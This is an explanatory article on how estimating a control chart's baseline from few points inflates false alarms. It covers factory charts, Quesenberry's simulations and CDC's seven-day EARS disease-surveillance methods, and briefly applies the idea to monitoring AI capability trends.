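# False alarms from trend-monitoring charts whose baseline is estimated from few points

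## How a monitoring chart uses its baseline, and what counts as a false alarm

A control chart is a graph that plots measurements in time order against a pair of limits, and raises an alarm when a measurement, or a running summary of several, falls outside them. Walter Shewhart proposed the first one in 1924. Manufacturers adopted control charts to monitor the quality of their goods, hospitals and public-health agencies followed, and the same idea is now used to monitor trends in the capabilities of AI systems. Every chart needs a baseline, which describes how the process behaves when nothing has changed and in practice has to be estimated from past data. A chart's stated false-alarm rate is usually calculated as if the baseline were exactly right. The resulting error may be small with thousands of past observations, but with only ten or twenty, false alarms can be many times more frequent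 than the stated rate.

### The two phases

*What are Control Charts?*, a page in NIST's engineering handbook, describes the usual layout. A centre line marks the mean of the process when it is undisturbed, or *in control*. An upper and a lower control limit are set far enough from that line that almost every point will fall between them while the process stays in control. The readings of an in-control process still vary, but the pattern of variation stays the same. Any alarm in that state is a false alarm, however odd the reading looks.

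The work has two phases, which Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) describe step by step in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*. In Phase I, the baseline phase, an analyst gathers a stretch of past observations, checks them as a set for outliers and instability, removes readings with a known and removable cause, then fits a model and sets limits. In Phase II, the monitoring phase, the analyst compares each new observation with those limits as it arrives.

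The split is needed because a change is hard to detect against data that already contain it. Suppose a machine's output jumps by ten units halfway through the past record, and the analyst calculates the mean and standard deviation from the whole record. The centre line then lies five units above the old level and five below the new one, and the jump inflates the standard deviation, so another jump of the same size may not trigger an alarm.

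A set of estimates passes from one phase to the other. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, stress that these estimates remain uncertain because they come from a finite stretch of data, but that later decisions often treat them as fixed. A limit calculated as if the estimate were the true value is a *plug-in limit*.

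### False-alarm rate and run length

The false-alarm rate, p, is the probability that a single in-control observation triggers an alarm. The run length is the number of observations up to and including the first alarm, and its mean is the average run length, or ARL. If the observations are independent and p is the same for each, the first observation triggers no alarm with probability 1 − p, and the expected number of further observations is then still the ARL. So ARL = 1 + (1 − p) × ARL, where the 1 counts the first observation, and solving this gives ARL = 1/p.

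If readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the limits are three standard deviations either side of the centre, a reading falls above the upper limit with probability 0.00135 and below the lower one with the same probability. So p is 0.0027 and the ARL is 370.4. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) gives the same ARL for this design when the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation. Rates calculated on that assumption are usually called "nominal".

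The standard deviation of the run length is √(1 − p)/p, almost as large as the mean. Half of such charts will have raised a false alarm by observation 257, and about one in twenty within the first 20 observations.

The 0.0027 rate is a convention, and NIST describes the customary two in a thousand as purely arbitrary. Zwetsloot and colleagues want the ARL to be chosen by weighing the cost of false alarms against the cost of missed signals. They mention a monitor of dengue-related mosquito counts whose designers aimed for ten years between false signals, which means an ARL of 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data. Converting the ARL to calendar time matters for slow series, because at four new points a year an ARL of 370 means an average of more than ninety years between false alarms.

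### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

A Shewhart chart tests each observation separately. The standardised deviation at time t, zₜ, is the observation minus the centre, divided by the standard deviation. The chart signals when zₜ is above 3 or below −3. With a centre of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, the limits are 44 and 56. A reading of 56.5 raises an alarm, but ten readings of 55 in a row do not, even though such a run is very unlikely to occur by chance.

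The cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the deviations up. Its upward version is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with S₀ = 0,

and it signals when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains why the formula is not a plain running total. A plain total of in-control deviations wanders further and further from zero as time passes. Subtracting the reference value k gives it a steady downward pull, which only an upward shift larger than k can overcome on average. The reset to zero discards a negative balance, which would otherwise delay the response to a later shift.

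With k = 0.5 and h = 4.095, the readings of 55 (z = 2.5) raise the sum from 0 to 2, 4 and then 6, and the alarm comes at the third reading. Bourazas gives a less obvious example with simulated data, k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, in which the process mean rises slightly after the tenth sample. The next three standardised values are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90. None reaches 3, so a Shewhart chart gives no alarm, but the sum rises from 1.57 to 3.40, 4.14 and then 6.79, which exceeds h.

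The usual choice for k is half the shift that the analyst wants to detect, and a common default is 0.5, for shifts of one standard deviation. The limit h then fixes the ARL. The rule ARL = 1/p no longer applies, since the chance of an alarm at any step depends on how high the sum already stands, but an approximation due to David Siegmund works well when k is not large:

ARL ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166).

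For k = 0.5 and h = 3.502 it gives about 202, against an exact 200. Because h sits in the exponent, small changes in it go a long way. Raising h from 4.095 to 5.071 takes the ARL from 370 to 1,000. (These figures are for a chart that looks for upward shifts only. Running a downward chart beside it with the same limit halves the ARL.)

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots Wₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)Wₜ₋₁, where yₜ is the reading at time t. W is a weighted average of the readings so far, and each reading's weight shrinks by a constant factor at every time step. The chart signals when W leaves its limits. A small λ suits small but lasting shifts, and λ = 1 gives a Shewhart chart.

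All these ARLs assume that readings are independent and normally distributed. If either assumption fails, a chart's actual ARL can differ from its nominal one even when the baseline is perfect. If half of each reading's deviation carries over into the next, a CUSUM chart with a nominal ARL of 200 has an actual ARL of 38, according to Bourazas's figures. Skewed data can also cause more false alarms. In an example from NIST, counts of rare events that average 0.8 exceed the upper three-sigma limit with probability 0.009, while a normal distribution would give about 0.001. Estimating the baseline introduces a separate error, which occurs even when readings are normal and independent.

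### Many analysts, many baselines

If a hundred analysts each draw a baseline sample from the same in-control process and use it to set limits, their samples will differ by chance, and so will their limits and false-alarm rates. The *conditional ARL* is the ARL of one analyst's chart, given the sample used to build it. For a Shewhart chart, it is 1/p, with that chart's own p. A CUSUM chart has no such simple formula, but Gandy and Kvaløy, in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), point out that when the mean is estimated, the chart's ARL also depends on the estimate and is therefore random. The *unconditional ARL* is the mean of the conditional ARLs over all possible baseline samples. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, write this as E[N] = E[E[N | X]], where N is the run length and X is the baseline sample.

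An example with three analysts shows why the distinction matters. The true standard deviation is 1, all three analysts have the centre exactly right, and each sets limits at three times their own estimate of the standard deviation.

| Estimated standard deviation | Resulting limits | False-alarm rate | Conditional ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±2.4 | 0.0164 | 61 |
| 1.0 | ±3.0 | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 1.2 | ±3.6 | 0.0003 | about 3,140 |

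The mean of the three ARLs is about 1,190, more than three times the nominal 370, but the mean of the three false-alarm rates is also above nominal, at 0.0065, or 2.4 times the nominal rate. The mean ARL is high because one very quiet chart dominates it. The analyst with the low estimate, whose limits are too narrow, still gets a false alarm every 61 observations on average. For this reason, Does and colleagues warn that a chart with the right performance in expectation may still leave a large probability of unsatisfactory performance for an individual user.

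Lombard and Hawkins object to part of this picture for charts whose user discards the baseline after every alarm and collects a new one. Each new baseline brings a new conditional ARL, so over a long series of runs the observed run lengths average out to the unconditional value. Lombard and Hawkins compare the many-analysts argument to complaining that the ordinary two-sample t-test no longer has its stated significance level when one of the two samples is held fixed, which nobody counts as a defect of the test.

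The objection is sound where new baselines can be collected, as they often can in a factory. It is weaker for a historical trend. The history of AI has happened only once, so an analyst who gets a false alarm from a line through its early points cannot collect new ones. The conditional ARL is therefore the one that applies to this analyst. Nobody can compute it without knowing the true baseline, so analysts still use averages over possible baselines as a guide to what to expect.

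### Baselines for AI trends

A chart for a steady process needs two estimates, a centre and a standard deviation. Capability scores rise over time, so the analyst fits a line to the baseline points and monitors the residuals, the gaps between new points and the line. This requires estimating the line's *level* at some reference date, its *slope*, and the *scatter* of the points around it. An error in the level shifts every residual by the same amount, while an error in the slope shifts later residuals more than earlier ones. Underestimating the scatter puts both limits too close to the line.

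A short series provides little data for three estimates. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend an approach that needs even more data, fitting the model to one part of the baseline and measuring the residuals on another, because a fitted line lies closer to the points used to fit it than to new ones. Anthropic's baseline for its own models, a later case, consists of eight models, so an even split would leave four to fit the line and four to estimate the scatter.

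More data would help, but there are few data points at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but fits its trend line only to the 17 that set a new record when they were released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also uses only record-setting models by default. It compares several possible trend curves, and the shortest stretches of data it fits them to contain only four or five points.

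Including older points in the baseline also has a drawback, because they may belong to a different trend. Epoch AI found that two line segments fit the 17 records better than one, with the index rising about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it is unclear which points a baseline should leave out. The early scores are also less precise, since fewer benchmarks cover the older models. GPT-4's score from March 2023 has a confidence interval 18 points wide, more than two years of progress at the earlier pace, while the interval for OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 is 5 points wide. In the later analysis, two separate lines described the data best on three of four measures, one for models trained to reason at length before they answer and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times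 as fast.

Based on the dates and scores in Epoch AI's table, six of the 17 records fall before the break and eleven after it. An analyst who started the baseline at the break would therefore have had at most eleven points by the end of 2025, and each point used for the baseline would leave one fewer to monitor.

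## A factory chart with limits set from 25 samples

Factories can usually collect far more than eleven points. Quality-control textbooks usually advise taking 20 to 30 samples of five items each while the process is stable, calculating the limits, and treating those limits as correct from then on. Quesenberry (1992) tested this advice in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, a report that preceded his better-known 1993 journal article. He thought the rule apparently came from practical experience, and he concluded that charts built on it can sometimes mislead their users.

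A "sample" in this rule is a subgroup of five items. The operator measures all five and plots their mean as one point, so 25 samples contain 125 measurements. Many series have only one reading per period, and a common recommendation for these is similar, to collect 25 or 30 single readings. A baseline of 25 single readings contains a fifth of the data that the original rule requires. Single readings come first here because their mathematics is simpler.

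### The exact false-alarm rate

Suppose an analyst takes m independent baseline readings from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calculates their mean x̄ and standard deviation s. The analyst then takes a new reading x while the process is still in control.

In the gap x − x̄, the new reading x has variance σ², and the baseline mean x̄ has variance σ²/m because different baseline readings would give a different mean. The two are independent, so the gap has variance σ²(1 + 1/m). Dividing the gap by σ√(1 + 1/m) therefore gives a standard normal variable.

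The analyst does not know σ and has to divide by s instead. With normal data, s is independent of both x̄ and x, and (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A standard normal variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom has, by definition, Student's t distribution. So

t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m))

follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal one, because s is sometimes too small and then makes an ordinary deviation look large.

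An upper three-sigma limit triggers an alarm when x exceeds x̄ + 3s, or equivalently when t exceeds 3/√(1 + 1/m). For m = 25 that threshold is 2.942, and a t variable with 24 degrees of freedom exceeds it with probability 0.0036, compared with the nominal rate of 0.00135. With a lower limit as well, the rate is 0.0071 instead of 0.0027. Most of the excess comes from estimating σ by s. If the analyst knew σ and estimated only the mean, the one-sided rate would be 0.0016.

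| Single baseline readings | One-sided false-alarm rate | Multiple of the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94% | 6.9 |
| 25 | 0.36% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.23% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1.3 |
| 300 | 0.15% | 1.1 |
| True values known | 0.135% | 1 |

The number of excess false alarms falls quickly at first and then slowly as the baseline gets longer. It is largest for very short baselines, such as the seven days that some disease-surveillance systems use.

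Subgroups of five do better because each one supplies its own estimate of the spread. For 30 subgroups, Quesenberry calculated a two-sided false-alarm rate of 0.00378, which is 1.4 times the nominal 0.0027. His formula gives about 0.0040 for 25, so the textbook rule looks fairly good on this measure. Long before his work, Proschan and Savage had questioned the usual assumption that past data fix the mean and standard deviation with negligible error, in *Effect of Total Sample Size on Level of Significance*, a report for the US National Bureau of Standards.

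However, all these rates are averages over baselines. If 10,000 analysts each drew their own 25 readings and then checked one new reading against an upper limit, about 36 of them would get a false alarm, instead of the 13 or 14 expected at the nominal rate. But a factory draws one baseline and checks hundreds of new readings against it, so any error in that baseline affects every check.

### One baseline with a fixed error

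If the centre line is exactly right and only the estimated standard deviation, s, is wrong, the limits lie 3W true standard deviations from the centre, where W is s/σ and σ is the true standard deviation. The false-alarm rate is then 2Φ(−3W), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht derive this formula in *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̄ Control Chart* and use it to study how much the rate varies from user to user.

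If s is 10% too low, the limits lie at ±2.7, the false-alarm rate is 0.0069 and the ARL is about 144. If s is 10% too high, the limits lie at ±3.3, the rate is 0.00097 and the ARL is about 1,030. The correct ARL is 370, so the low estimate shortens the average run between false alarms by about 226 observations and the high estimate lengthens it by about 660.

The first user gets false alarms at 2.6 times the nominal rate, and the mean of the two users' rates, 0.0040, is also above nominal. The mean of the two ARLs is still almost 590 because the chart with fewer false alarms raises it, as happened with the three analysts earlier.

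Errors of 10% are common with 25 single readings, where the standard error of s is about 14% of σ. In about 27% of baselines s will be at least 10% too low, and in about 22% at least 10% too high. Applying the formula to the whole distribution of s, again with a correct centre line, gives these results:

- One user in ten has an ARL of 65 or less.
- One user in ten has an ARL of about 2,400 or more.
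- About 54% of users have an ARL below the nominal 370.
- The unconditional ARL is about 1,400.

The average run length (ARL), averaged across users, is nearly four times the nominal value, but more than half of users get more false alarms than the nominal ARL implies.

With even shorter baselines, the unconditional ARL becomes meaningless. If the limits lie c standard deviations from the centre, the ARL grows roughly as e^(c²/2), which is e^(4.5s²/σ²) when c = 3s/σ. The probability density of s²/σ² falls roughly as e^(−(m − 1)s²/(2σ²)). The unconditional ARL is an average over all values of s, so it is finite only if the density falls faster than the ARL grows, which requires (m − 1)/2 to be greater than 4.5. With ten or fewer readings it is therefore infinite, even though at m = 10 the probability of a false alarm on the next reading is seven times what the analyst intended.

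Errors in the centre line, by contrast, can only make false alarms more frequent on a two-sided chart. If x̄ is 0.2σ too high, which is one standard error for 25 readings, the lower limit is 2.8 standard deviations from the true mean and the upper limit is 3.2. The nearer limit gains more false alarms than the farther one loses, so the ARL falls from 370 to 308. At an error of 0.4σ, it falls to 200.

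Ugwu and Udom (2025), in *Performance of Phase II Control Chart for Location*, calculated the effects of estimating the mean and the standard deviation separately, for subgroups of five. With 20 subgroups, the unconditional ARL is 311 when only the mean is estimated and 511 when only the standard deviation is. When both are unknown, as they usually are, Quesenberry's simulations give 434. The two effects shift the average in opposite directions, which makes it look closer to 370 than the individual charts are. They do not cancel on a chart whose limits are both too narrow and off-centre.

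### What Quesenberry's simulations found

Quesenberry used the run length to judge how large a baseline should be. For each baseline size he drew readings from a normal distribution, set three-sigma limits from them, and then drew new in-control readings until one fell outside. He repeated this many times and recorded the mean and the standard deviation of the run lengths. Some of his results are:

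| Baseline | Unconditional ARL | Standard deviation of run length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 subgroups of five | 434 | 754 |
| 30 subgroups of five | 403 | 563 |
| 100 subgroups of five | 381 | 419 |
| 50 single readings | 1,106 | 8,923 |
| 100 single readings | 574 | 1,218 |
| 300 single readings | 428 | 561 |
| 2,000 single readings | 379 | 398 |
| True values known | 370 | 370 |

In the second column, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and for 50 single readings it is eight times larger. With known values it would be slightly smaller than the mean. The difference arises because all readings on one chart are checked against the same limits, so the alarms are no longer independent. If the limits are too narrow, the first false alarm tends to come early, and if they are too wide, it may not come for thousands of readings. Quesenberry describes a large number of quite short runs balanced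 by a few very long ones. *Run length distributions and economic design of X̄ charts* reports the same pattern from numerical integration, with more probability in both tails of the distribution when the variance is unknown.

For single readings, he recommended a baseline of at least 300, ten times the usual target, and found that charts behaved essentially like those with true limits only at about 2,000. Both figures depend partly on his use of the average difference between consecutive readings to estimate σ. This method is customary for such charts but less precise than s when the process is stable. A chart based on s would need somewhat fewer readings, though still far more than 25 or 30. Jardim and colleagues cite later papers by Chen (1997) and Chakraborti (2000) for the same general finding, that the run length behaves on average as it would with known values only when the baseline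 is large.

Small baselines also make real changes harder to detect. After a shift of one standard deviation, a single-reading chart with true limits takes 44 readings on average to raise an alarm. In Quesenberry's simulations, a chart with limits estimated from 50 baseline readings took an average of 91. Users with very wide limits wait longest for a true alarm, and their long runs between false alarms make the in-control average look good.

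A few extreme charts distort the median run length less than the mean. Ugwu and Udom quote medians that Chakraborti calculated in 2007 for subgroups of five with both values unknown. The median is 194 for 20 subgroups, 211 for 30, 227 for 50 and 241 for 100, compared with 257 when both values are known. With 20 subgroups, the mean is 17% above its nominal value and the median is 25% below. For baselines of 30 and 100 subgroups, run lengths are shorter than nominal at every percentile up to about the 82nd. Only the longest runs are longer than nominal, and they raise the mean.

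### Differences between users

Even the median pools the charts of many users. Quesenberry's figures also contain information on how much those charts differ from each other, although he did not use them for this. Let A be the conditional ARL of one user's chart. Given the baseline, the run length on that chart has variance A² − A. The variance over all charts is the mean of A² − A plus the variance of A itself, which comes to

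(standard deviation of run length)² = 2 × Var(A) + ARL² − ARL.

For 30 subgroups of five, with an ARL of 403 and a run-length standard deviation of 563, this gives A a standard deviation of about 280. For 300 single readings, the baseline Quesenberry recommended, it gives about 260. A user who follows his advice therefore still has little idea whether their chart's ARL is 200 or 700.

In 2015, Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues used this spread to judge how much baseline data a chart needs. Earlier researchers had looked for the amount that makes a chart perform on average as if the true values were known, and had arrived at 400/(n − 1) subgroups of size n, which is 100 subgroups of five. Saleh and colleagues looked for the amount that would make the conditional ARLs of different users similar. According to Jardim and colleagues, that amount was 1,200 subgroups of five, or 6,000 measurements.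 A factory that took one subgroup an hour, day and night, would need 50 days to collect them, and the process would have to stay unchanged throughout. Saleh and colleagues concluded that no realistic baseline is large enough to give confidence that the ARL is near its intended value, and they drew similar conclusions for single readings.

The number is so large because the ARL is very sensitive to s. Near three sigma, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the ARL by about 10%. The standard error of s also falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of measurements. It is about 1% with 1,200 subgroups of five, and halving it would take 4,800.

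Jardim and colleagues framed the question in terms of the false-alarm rate and found that even more subgroups were needed. They assumed that the mean was known, which makes the problem easier, and calculated the false-alarm rate that only one user in ten would exceed. For a nominal rate of 0.0027 and subgroups of five, the result is 0.0072 with 20 subgroups, 0.0050 with 50 and 0.0042 with 100. By their formula, a factory would need roughly 2,200 subgroups to be 90% confident that its rate was no more than 10% above nominal. In *Xbar Chart with Estimated Parameters*, Jardim (2018) extended the calculation to charts where the mean is also unknown and found that the requirement can reach 3,000 subgroups.

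How much this matters depends on how badly a false alarm disrupts work. A rate of 0.0042 instead of 0.0027 means one false alarm in 240 points rather than one in 370. A factory where an operator can check a machine in five minutes may reasonably accept that, but one that has to stop a production line after each alarm may not. Thousands of subgroups are needed only if the stated rate must hold almost exactly for nearly every user, and few factories need that much precision. But 25 or 30 single readings are too few even by a looser standard, because one user in ten would get a false alarm every 65 readings or sooner, even with a perfect centre line.

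Statisticians now largely agree that estimating a chart's limits affects its performance. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, reviewed the early work and noted that many studies of chart performance still assumed known values. Two decades later, Jiang and Yang treat it as established that a chart with estimated limits can have different run lengths from those its designer calculated. Ugwu and Udum (2025), in *Setbacks of Joint Location and Dispersion Control Charts*, call the harm well known and say it is especially large for small and moderate baselines. They add that factories often run one chart for the mean and another for the spread. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.0027, the pair has a rate of 0.0054 and an average run length (ARL) of 185 even when all the true values are known. With estimated values, the pair's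 unconditional ARL rises above 185, so here too the average suggests fewer false alarms than the charts were designed to give.

Researchers agree less on the best measure of performance. Some prefer the median to the mean, and others want guarantees for the individual user. Whichever measure is used, collecting more data is seldom practical, and much recent work instead widens the limits to allow for estimation error.

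## A disease alarm with a seven-day baseline

Public-health agencies often have to start monitoring with far fewer readings than a factory can collect. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), a widely used system that needs only a seven-day baseline to monitor daily counts, such as the number of people who arrive at an emergency department with a fever. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) describes EARS as a "drop-in" system, meant for a few weeks of surveillance around an event like the Olympic Games, where little or no earlier data exist. Most older methods needed at least five years of past data, according to *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005). After the anthrax letters of 2001, health departments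 wanted something they could start much sooner, and EARS became a standard tool.

### Which seven days

EARS has three methods, called C1, C2 and C3. C1 calculates the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Unusually low counts don't trigger an alarm. C2 does the same but skips the two days before today, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago.

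C2's lag keeps the first days of an outbreak out of its baseline. Suppose the last seven counts have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which puts the limit at 19, and an outbreak lifts the daily count to 18. Neither method raises an alarm on the first day. On the second day, the 18 replaces, say, a 10 in C1's baseline, raising C1's limit to about 24. The outbreak does not affect C2's limit until two days later.

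C3 adds the amounts by which the C2 statistic exceeds 1 today and on each of the two previous days, and raises an alarm when the total is above 2. C2 values of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 give 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, so C3 raises an alarm even though no single day came near three standard deviations.

The C stands for CUSUM, but Fricker and colleagues point out that C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts with a moving baseline, because neither carries anything over from one day to the next.

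### False alarms from estimation alone

The t distribution that gave the exact false-alarm rate for 25 factory readings also gives it for seven. The threshold is 3/√(1 + 1/7), or 2.81, and a t variable with six degrees of freedom exceeds it with probability 0.0155. So C1 raises an alarm on about 1.5% of ordinary days, about eleven times the nominal 0.135%, even if the counts are normal and independent and their mean never changes. C2 has the same rate because its lagged baseline also contains seven days.

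Most of the excess again comes from estimating the standard deviation. If the analyst knew its true value and estimated only the mean, the false alarm rate would be 0.25%. With seven readings, one estimate in ten is less than 61% of the true value, which puts the limit at most about 1.8 true standard deviations above the baseline mean.

The height of the limit also matters, because estimation error distorts the far tail of a distribution more than the middle. With the same seven days, a limit of two standard deviations would give 5.5% false alarms, only 2.4 times the nominal 2.3%. *Is the answer to everything Gaussian?* (2018), a statistician's blog post, works through a milder case, a disease monitor with about 15 baseline days and a limit of two standard deviations. Its false-alarm rate is 3.7%, where a user would probably expect 2.5%. The post calls this difference ignorable, but EARS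 has a much shorter baseline and a higher limit.

One false alarm every 65 days may be tolerable for a single series, but health departments monitor many. *A Pilot Study of Aberration Detection Algorithms with Simulated Data* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2007) reports that New York State applied C2 to six groups of symptoms at each of 130 hospitals, making 780 series. Together, these would produce about one false alarm a day at the nominal rate and twelve at 1.5%.

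### A baseline that moves every day

EARS recalculates its baseline every day, unlike a factory that keeps one fixed baseline. Each day the seven-day window drops its oldest reading and adds a new one, so after a week none of the old readings remain. A limit that is too low this week will therefore probably be closer to the correct level soon.

Over a year, one series uses 52 separate baselines and produces between five and six false alarms on average. Another user with the same kind of data can expect a similar number. The average rate over all possible baselines is therefore a good guide to what one EARS user will experience, although it was a poor guide to any individual factory chart.

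If the baseline were seven fixed readings, the unconditional average run length (ARL) would be infinite. The EARS baseline moves forward each day, so a very wide limit lasts only for days. The long-run mean gap between false alarms is therefore the reciprocal of the daily false-alarm probability, 1/0.0155, or about 65 days.

None of this lowers the average rate of false alarms; it only spreads them evenly among users. The drawback is that a slow rise in illness enters the baseline and raises the limit. The method also depends on a steady supply of new readings. With four new points a year, replacing a seven-point baseline would take almost two years.

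### What real counts add

Daily patient counts are seldom normally distributed or independent, and their mean changes. Hutwagner and colleagues at CDC tested EARS on simulated counts with a skewed distribution, adjusted for days of the week, holidays, seasons and trends. Six of their 56 data sets contained no outbreaks, so every alarm in them was false. C1 and C2 each raised a false alarm on 2.8% of days, and C3 did on 4.8%.

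For C1 and C2, estimating the baseline from seven days raises the false-alarm rate from 0.135% to about 1.5%, and the other features of the data raise it to 2.8%. This split is rough because the effects interact.

A long baseline helps only if the older data still represent current conditions, and in this test it did not guarantee fewer false alarms. A CUSUM that compared each count with the mean for the same period in the previous five years raised false alarms on 11.3% of days, while another method with five years of data did so on 1.7%.

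A baseline of seven consecutive days contains every day of the week once, so a weekly pattern also inflates the standard deviation. If counts are higher by a fixed amount on Mondays and otherwise constant, Monday's count is always 2.27 standard deviations above the baseline mean, whether the excess is five patients or fifty. A regular weekly pattern of any shape therefore cannot raise an alarm by itself at a limit of three. However, a smaller chance increase is enough to raise an alarm on busy days than on quiet ones. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, accordingly warn of many alerts on Mondays and Tuesdays and few at weekends. The weekly pattern may raise or lower the total number of alarms.

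Low counts cause a different problem. If a rare symptom has not appeared for a week, the mean and standard deviation are both zero and the C1 statistic is undefined. Some systems therefore impose a minimum standard deviation, but if the minimum is 0.2, a single patient puts the count five standard deviations above the mean. Replacing the EARS limit with one from the t distribution would not fix this problem. In the blog post's simulations of small proportions, t-based limits gave false-alarm rates of up to 7% instead of 2.5%.

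Correlation between days also causes false alarms. In *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2005) found a correlation of 0.44 between one day's count of respiratory infections and the next at a Florida hospital. In their simulations, such correlation raised the false-alarm rate, though C2 was affected least. They also found that C3, which CDC had presented as the most sensitive method, detects no more than C2 at the same false-alarm rate.

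Real data allow a second estimate of how much of the problem is due to the short baseline. Tokars and colleagues used records from 308 US military health facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments to find how high the C2 limit had to be for alerts to occur on exactly 1% of days. With normal counts, the limit would be 2.3 standard deviations if the baseline were known and about 3.4 if it were estimated from seven readings. For military facilities that averaged four to six cases a day, it was 3.9. By this measure, estimation accounts for about two-thirds of the increase from 2.3 to 3.9, and the rest comes from weekday effects, skewed counts and some real outbreaks left in the data.

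Such a limit does not carry over from one series to another. Fricker and colleagues simulated twelve patterns of illness that differed in counts, seasonality and random variation, and adjusted each method's limit until the method averaged 100 days between false signals. The required limit ranged from 2.7 to 8.2 for C1 and from 3.0 to 18.2 for C3. A health department that leaves every limit at its standard value will therefore get few false alarms in some series and many in others.

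### Longer baselines

Chang and colleagues joined counts from two New York emergency departments into ten-year series and added 64 small artificial outbreaks. They compared C2 with W2, a CDC variant that keeps separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. The table gives their results for stomach and bowel complaints. The false signals are calculated from their figures for all signals and the share that were correct. The t column assumes a limit of three standard deviations throughout, although Chang and colleagues state that limit only for C2.

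| Method and baseline | False alarms per 100 days, from the t distribution | False signals per 100 days, in the test | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, 7 days | 1.5 | 2.5 | 59% |
| W2, 7 days | 1.5 | 1.9 | 62% |
| W2, 14 days | 0.6 | 0.9 | 53% |
| W2, 28 days | 0.3 | 0.3 | 51% |

Lengthening the baseline from seven days to 28 removed more than four-fifths of W2's false signals, which is close to the reduction the t distribution predicts. W2 also detected fewer outbreaks, but that is hard to interpret because any method that signals more often will catch more outbreaks by chance.

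Tokars and colleagues avoided this difficulty by holding alerts at 1% of days for every version. They added artificial cases to the real counts and measured how often each version detected them. With the minimum standard deviation set at 1, lengthening the baseline from seven days to 14 and then 28 raised detection in the emergency departments from 50% to 59% and then 63%. The military figures were 52%, 59% and 62%. The longer baseline made the standard deviation steadier but did not make the expected count more accurate. According to the t result, most of the error comes from the standard deviation.

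In the same study, the military facilities, mostly outpatient clinics, saw only 3% to 4% of their weekly visits on each weekend day. Using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends raised detection there from 52% to 65% without lengthening the seven-day baseline. Emergency departments are about as busy on Sundays as on Wednesdays, and separate baselines made no difference there.

New York City's health department also tried baselines of 14 and 28 days but kept seven. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that it did so because the longer baselines had little effect on the mean absolute residual, the average gap between expected and actual counts. Tokars and colleagues had also found no effect on that measure. But the measure depends only on the expected count, so it cannot show whether a longer baseline improves the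 standard deviation, and the New York result is weak evidence against a longer baseline.

Fricker and colleagues tested baselines of up to 56 days. They predicted each day's count with a regression on the preceding days and ran a CUSUM on the prediction errors. In one scenario with medium-sized outbreaks, C1 and C2 caught between 25% and 35% of them, while the CUSUM with a 56-day baseline caught nearly 80% of the longest ones. With a seven-day baseline, the CUSUM did about as well as EARS. A Shewhart chart with the same 56-day baseline missed many more outbreaks than the CUSUM, so the longer baseline explains only part of the improvement. The simulated seasons were also smoother than real ones, which probably helped the regression.

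They advise starting a new system with seven days of data, letting the baseline grow as more arrive, and dropping old days only once the baseline is long enough. This lets the system start quickly and limits the worst false-alarm rates to the first few weeks.

### EARS today

CDC's current surveillance platform collects data from more than 7,500 health-care facilities, according to *Mapping the Surveillance Data Infrastructure in the U.S.*, and analysts use it through a system called ESSENCE, which still includes a modified form of C2. CDC's *alert switch*, the documentation for one of its detection programs, describes a method that uses a regression but switches to an EWMA chart when the regression fits the data poorly. The default baseline is 28 days, four times C2's seven, and the two-day lag is the same. According to a second CDC document, *pynssp.detectors package*, one of the EWMA settings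 gives the current day a weight of 0.9 to approximate C2.

The original methods remain in use elsewhere. *Mixed-methods evaluation and enhancement of Peel Public Health's heat-related illness emergency department visit surveillance system* describes how the Ontario agency applies C1, C2 and C3 to emergency visits for heat-related illness. Brazilian researchers adapted C1 and C2 to weekly data for *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, using baselines of eight and twelve weeks and replacing the fixed three standard deviations with a choice of alarm probabilities.

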